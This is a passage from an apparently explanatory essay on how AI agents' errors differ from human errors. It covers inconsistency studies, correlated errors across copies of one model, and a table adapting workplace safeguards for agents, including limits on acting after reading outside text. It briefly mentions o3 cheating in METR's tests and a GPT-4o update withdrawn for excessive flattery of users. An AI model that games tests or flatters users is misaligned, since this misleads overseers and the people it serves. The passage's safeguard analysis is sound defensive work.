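Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The share of error due to inconsistency rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer runs usually come from harder questions, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent, although accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest, where the trend was noisy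 and, if anything, reversed.

They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes beyond their evidence in one respect, because their tasks had clear right answers. They acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Such training may explain o3's cheating in METR's tests.

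Inconsistency isn't unique to agents. In 2007 Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen reported that when software professionals estimated the same tasks twice, their two estimates differed by 71% on average. Without human data on tasks of different lengths, nobody can tell whether inconsistency grows faster with task length in agents than in people. Unlike a person who tries again, a restarted agent doesn't remember its first attempt. Averaging E answers to a question cut the variance to about 1/E in one of Hägele and colleagues' experiments. This works less well for actions, because refunds, for example, can't be averaged after an agent has paid them.

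### One error in many copies

Models from different families share some errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found such shared errors on its hardest questions. Copies of one model share far more errors, including any fault that an update introduces. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively.

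Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain error on any day. If their errors are independent, about ten agents make it each day, and rarely more than 20. If the errors all share one cause, no agent makes the error on about 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 make it on the other day. The average is still ten a day, but a team that can correct 20 errors a day would be overwhelmed on that day.

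Shared training has a similar effect on people. Other operators with the same training as those at Three Mile Island might also have cut back the emergency cooling. But people also learn from different supervisors and past jobs, and a bad course takes months to reach everyone. People therefore make this kind of error too, though copies of a model can make it much faster and more uniformly. Corrections also spread faster, because a developer can replace a faulty model everywhere within hours.

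### Human errors that agents lack

Some human errors also have no counterpart in agents, most clearly those caused by tiredness. In a randomized trial that Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published in 2004, hospital interns on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, made 36% more serious errors than interns on shorter shifts. Agents don't make motor slips either. An agent that operates a screen can click the wrong button, but it does so because it misjudged a position in an image.

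Models also seem to have less trouble than people keeping track of several things at once. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, extra demands on working memory made almost no difference to the models, whose errors came mostly from failing to follow the program's logic. The study tested small models reading short pieces of code, however, and an agent can still lose information when its context fills up.

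### Safeguards designed around people

Many safeguards rest on assumptions about how people fail, and alien errors can make those assumptions wrong.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | Change for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the hardest items | Errors gather where the work is difficult | Check some easy items at random as well |
| Passing an exam before working alone | Someone who can do the hard cases can do the easy ones | Test easy cases too, several times each |
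| Signed records | A detailed record means that somebody did the work | Compare the record with its source, or have software write it from the logs |
| Telling staff whose orders to follow | They can tell an order from something they have read | Limit what an agent can do after it reads outside text |
| Spreading work across several staff | They rarely all fail on the same day | Introduce updates gradually |

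The difference in the first row can greatly affect how many errors a reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 20 of 100 invoices, ten of which contain errors. If a person prepared them and eight of the errors are in the 20 hardest invoices, checking those finds eight errors. If an agent prepared them and its errors are spread evenly, the same checks find two. The Korean exam results suggest that real models fall somewhere in between. A reviewer can find out where an agent's errors tend to be by checking a random sample first.
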